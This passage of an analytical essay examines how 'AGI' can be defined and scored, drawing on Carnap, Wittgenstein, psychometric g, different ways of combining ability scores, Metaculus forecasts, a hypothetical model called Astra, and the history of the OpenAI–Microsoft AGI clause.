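The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those rules are patternless, and no one would need them. No physical object could be general in LeCun's sense, so people who disagree about whether Astra is general must mean something else by the word. His argument does show that "general" has to refer to some range of problems. If that range is the human one, it reflects the history of a single species, and an intelligent dolphin would presumably include echolocation in its own list.

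### Values in the definition

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that nobody can define AGI without deciding what is valuable. They call intelligence a *thick concept*, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone healthy, for example, describes her body and implies that it is in a good state. A list of abilities for AGI likewise reflects a view of which abilities are worth having, and it can influence which machines companies build.

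Some lists are still better than others. Health is a thick concept too, but a definition that counted a broken leg as healthy would be a bad one. The argument means that people who include or exclude bodily skill should give a reason for their choice.

Some of the dispute is also about factual questions that call for experiments, such as whether a machine has to handle objects to learn what "heavy" means. In a footnote about human-like processes, Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors suggest that settling open empirical questions through definitions is bad practice. The same reasoning applies to a definition that requires a body because bodies are supposedly necessary for learning. Nobody using that definition could recognise a machine that had learned without a body as generally intelligent.

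A year later, Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues went further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps, including *generality debt*, or relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for. They list eight things that researchers mean by "general", including the variety of tasks a system can do, whether it saw similar tasks in training, and whether its performance surprises people. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals and try more than one approach to each.

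This is good advice about goals, because a laboratory that wants a machine to fold laundry or check proofs will learn more from aiming at that than at AGI. But it doesn't settle whether a claim like Jensen Huang's is true, and people will keep making such claims whatever goals researchers adopt. The one unifying goal suggested, if the field needs one, is supporting and benefiting human beings, which would be at least as hard to define as AGI.

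### Explication and family resemblance

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a way to choose between definitions in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it *explication*, the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. Carnap thought it made no sense to ask whether the replacement is correct. He judged it by four standards:

- It should be similar enough to the old concept to do most of the same work.
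- It should have exact rules of use.
- It should be fruitful, meaning that people can state many general laws with it.
- It should be as simple as the other three standards allow.

"Fish" once covered everything that lives in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales, because the remaining animals have much more in common. The new concept let zoologists say more about the animals it covered, though the old usage wasn't false.

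Carnap's standards can favour either side in the dispute about AGI. Adding bodily skill brings the definition closer to the everyday idea of what people can do, but the broader definition is fruitful only if bodily skill tends to accompany the other abilities. In people, reasoning and the ability to handle everyday objects usually occur together, so using one word for both has rarely caused trouble. If machines often have one ability without the other, two words would be more useful, because a single word would obscure the difference.

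Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether everything a concept covers must share a feature. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he used games as an example. Many involve winning and losing, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does neither. Some need skill and others only luck. Wittgenstein found overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family, but no feature common to all games. If intelligence is like this, no single ability is required for it, and a system counts as intelligent because it has enough of the relevant features.

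The bet between Marcus and Brundage uses a family-resemblance definition, since a system can pass by completing any eight of the ten tasks. Two systems that pass must share at least six tasks (8 + 8 − 10). If the rule were five out of ten, two systems could pass without sharing any, and it would be hard to say why the same word applied to both. So a family-resemblance definition still needs a fairly high threshold.

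Wittgenstein also thought that people can draw a sharp boundary around a concept for a particular purpose. A pace was a useful measure of length before anyone fixed it at 75 centimetres, and fixing it made it useful for more things. On this view, two people can draw the boundary of AGI in different places without either being wrong, as long as they say what the boundary is for.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped develop the score of Hendrycks and colleagues but judged Astra by the ten tasks of the bet. But the bet is about ten months older than the score, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks to avoid an unwelcome result. He could reasonably use the score to describe progress and the tasks as strong evidence of generality, though it would have helped if he had said so.

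### Does any list describe something real?

A realist would reply that a definition can be accurate as well as useful. Chemists once called several yellow metals gold, and later found that one of them was an element with 79 protons in each atom. If general intelligence is a real property of this kind, some lists of abilities describe it more accurately than others, whatever people use them for.

The general factor *g* is the usual candidate in psychology. Warne and Burningham (2019) reanalysed 97 sets of test scores from 31 non-Western countries and found a general factor in 94 of them. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave 436 adults three different sets of tests and found that the general factors from the three correlated almost perfectly. The choice of tests therefore seems to matter little, as long as the set is large and varied.

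That is impressive evidence about people, but the tests were all mental, so it can't show whether bodily skill or long research belongs on the list. *Unsocial Intelligence* also repeats a complaint by the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". He worried that psychologists had set aside most of what people mean by intelligence and kept the part they could measure. A general factor could also appear across AI models just because models with more computing power and better data tend to do better at everything, even if the abilities had nothing else in common.

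Learning efficiency, Chollet's proposal, is a better candidate for machines because it could explain why one system picks up new skills and another doesn't. This explanation works only if efficiency at one kind of learning predicts efficiency at others. Results so far are mixed, since a model that nearly solved the first ARC-AGI test scored under 3% on the third.

Both candidates can be tested by checking whether a measure predicts performance on tasks it leaves out. Suppose researchers measured twenty systems on reasoning and learning, then gave each an unfamiliar robot arm and a three-month research project. If the first scores predicted the later results well, the short list would capture something real, and the two contested abilities would add little. If they didn't, anyone interested in those abilities would have to test them separately. Carnap would accept this test too, because a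 measure that predicts more is more fruitful.

### One system and five scores

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on both the list of abilities and how testers combine the scores. For example, a hypothetical system might score 95 out of 100 on eight abilities, but only 40 on bodily skill and 20 on long research.

| Way of combining the scores | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | (8 × 95 + 40 + 20) ÷ 10 | 82 |
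| Geometric mean of all ten | (95^8 × 40 × 20)^(1/10) | about 75 |
| Minimum | Lowest of the ten | 20 |
| Mean without bodily skill and research | (8 × 95) ÷ 8 | 95 |
| Mean with research divided into four abilities | (8 × 95 + 40 + 4 × 20) ÷ 13 | about 68 |

If the threshold for AGI is 80, the system passes by two of these methods and fails by three. The last row separately counts the four demands of a research programme: choosing problems, keeping results in memory, knowing when to give up and judging significance. This lowers the same system's mean by 14 points.

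An ordinary mean makes sense when strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. For example, a company that can give physical work to people and paperwork to the machine may care mostly about the machine's average usefulness.

A geometric mean suits abilities that multiply each other's effects. A research assistant who finds twice as many good ideas but finishes half as many experiments may be no more productive than before. Doubling any score multiplies the geometric mean by the same factor, so raising the research score from 20 to 40 increases the result from about 75 to about 80, while the ordinary mean rises by only two points. The drawback is that a single zero makes the whole result zero.

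Using the minimum score is right when every ability is indispensable. It is also the only one of these methods that treats each ability as a criterion, because a system that fails to meet a criterion fails overall, however good it is at everything else. If bodily skill is one of ten equally weighted abilities in a mean with a threshold of 80, it is not a criterion, because a system could score zero on it and 100 on the other nine and still pass with a mean of 90.

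But the minimum can be unfair, because it would give a paralysed physicist a very low score. It is also sensitive to measurement error. If a system's true level is 80 on all ten abilities, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest measured score will be about 72 on average.

In "A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI" (2025), Fares Fourati objected to the plain mean that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because it lets high scores in some domains compensate for failure in others. He proposed using a family of means instead:

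*M_p* = ((*x*₁^*p* + *x*₂^*p* + … + *x_n*^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *x*₁ to *x_n* are the scores, and *p* controls how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to low scores. Fourati averages the results over this range of *p* to avoid picking one value. The invented system gets about 74.

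Fourati's method reduces GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%, almost entirely because of its zero for storing new memories. If GPT-5 had scored 4 out of 10 in that domain, the plain mean would have risen to 61% and his measure to about 56%. A measure that can more than double after a modest improvement in one domain is hard to use for tracking progress. Still, it exposes GPT-5's lack of any ability in one domain, which the plain mean hides.

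The choice between the two means affects how far a system seems from AGI, but not whether it counts as AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. They require a score of 100, which a system can reach under either mean only with full marks in every domain.

Another option is to report the scores separately. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* treats generality and capability as separate, continuous scales, much like the two axes in *Levels of AGI*. A reader would learn more from being told that the invented system is excellent at eight things, poor with its hands and very poor at research than from any of the five totals.

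### Astra and the proposed tests

Researchers can't choose the most informative results if nobody has run the relevant tests. In September 2026 the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests for general intelligence that researchers had proposed over several decades. It concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

The proposals on its list have little in common. They include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, and benchmarks for driving and for robots that do science. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built the machine. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a machine would get a set of objects and have to solve any problem that someone can build from them.

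The society's table gives evidence from earlier GPT models, but not from Astra, for both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The society also acknowledges that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. The older evidence has some value because a newer model usually keeps its predecessors' abilities. But companies change how their models converse, and a model trained for office work might be worse at passing for a person.

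Astra's scores varied widely even on the tests that OpenAI did run. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes as a test of whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These percentages aren't directly comparable. A competent office worker might score above or below 41.4%, so testers need human results on the same tasks before they can use the score to judge generality.

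### Two forecasts with different lists

The forecasting site Metaculus asks separately when a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one will appear. An older version of the first question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four conditions that it describes as easy for a typical college-educated person. The second question also sets four conditions, all harder.

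| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | At least 75% in every subject of a broad examination, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or programming | Do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images | 90% on interview-level programming problems, with one attempt at each |
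| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions, using suitable robot hardware |

Both questions require a single system to meet every condition, so the minimum rule applies to the four results. The examination in the second question combines a minimum with a mean. Neither requires research that lasts years.

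In July 2026 the median Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The robotics requirement may explain only part of the 50-month gap, because the second question also has a harder Turing test and requires broad knowledge and programming. The two groups of forecasters may also differ. To isolate the effect of the robotics requirement, Metaculus would have to ask the same people about the harder list twice, once with the model car and once without it.

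The forecasts are also very uncertain. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, and the middle half ran from November 2027 to December 2041. That 14-year range is more than three times the gap between the two medians.

The 2028 forecast may seem late for conditions that an educated person can easily meet. One possible reason is that the older wording requires the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more, so a company might have to train a special model to satisfy the rule. The forecast may therefore partly depend on whether anyone chooses to run the official test.

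### Choosing a list for a purpose

A forecaster and a psychologist may need different lists because they want to know different things. The table shows how the treatment of the contested abilities depends on the list's purpose.

| Purpose | Intuition and tacit knowledge | Bodily skill | Long research | How to combine the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Study how the system reaches its judgments | Study its link with thinking | Study what sustains it | Keep them separate |
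| Labour forecast | Count the work that needs it | Count the work that needs it | Give it a small weight, since few jobs consist of it | Weight by paid hours |
| Safety threshold | Include it if it makes a dangerous task easier | Include it if the danger needs hands | Include it if the danger comes from automated research | Look at the most dangerous ability |
| Contract | Exclude it unless both parties accept a test | Exclude it unless both parties accept a test | Exclude it unless both parties accept a test | Use a result neither party can dispute |

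A theory of the mind should explain how abilities develop and depend on each other. A total score is of little use for this, because two systems can reach the same total in completely different ways. How a system gets its results also matters to such a theory, although an employer may care only about the results.

A labour forecaster needs to know which paid work machines can do. Suppose half of all paid hours need only the invented system's eight strong abilities, 45% also need bodily skill and 5% need long research. A forecaster who ignored bodily skill and long research would conclude that the system could do all the work, when it could do only half. OpenAI's GDPval tests tasks from 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a newsletter article, notes that each is a one-off task and not a job held for months. OpenAI didn't include a GDPval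 result in Astra's launch materials. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, but GDPval comes closer than OpenAI's other tests to the definition of AGI in the company's charter.

A safety threshold works differently because one ability can be enough to cause harm. A regulator who waited until a machine could also do physical tasks would act much too late. The invented system's minimum score is 20, but if one of its scores of 95 is for breaking into computers, it may already be dangerous. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity doesn't depend on whether a model is AGI. Business Standard reports that Astra crossed it by finding unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and building working attacks on them largely by itself.

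The purpose also determines which mistakes are worse. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Test-takers can also seem less able than they are, for instance because the procedure is unfamiliar. A scientist will usually want strong protection against overestimating ability, but a safety tester should worry more about underestimating it, since overlooking a dangerous ability can do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

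### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to define AGI, because for years some of their rights and payments depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to a news report he quotes, a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems that could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

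A profit threshold is much more exact than the charter's definition, but it poorly meets Carnap's standard of similarity. A company could reach the threshold with a narrow system that places advertisements, and it would earn nothing from a highly intelligent machine that it gave away. The threshold makes more sense as a way to decide when investors have received their share.

According to OpenAI (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft part of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, so it was sensible to let others check it. But the announcement didn't include the definition the panel would apply, and experts who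 disagreed about bodily skill or long research could have reached opposite verdicts on the same machine. In February 2026 a joint statement published by Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

Two months later the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same terms on 27 April. The payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The published terms don't mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to Tech Trenches, Greg Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

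The companies said the change would make their partnership simpler and more predictable. A fixed date, such as the end of 2030, does this well because applying it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Under the old terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By September, a declaration would no longer have affected those payments, so a wish to end them can't explain Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived, although a wish to attract investors still could.

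In late 2025, while the contract still depended on AGI, OpenAI's leaders were already discussing a different milestone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reported that Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. This goal is more specific than AGI, but a definition written after the machine exists can be made to fit whatever the machine does. Outsiders who want to check the claim would do better to publish their own test, with a passing score, beforehand.
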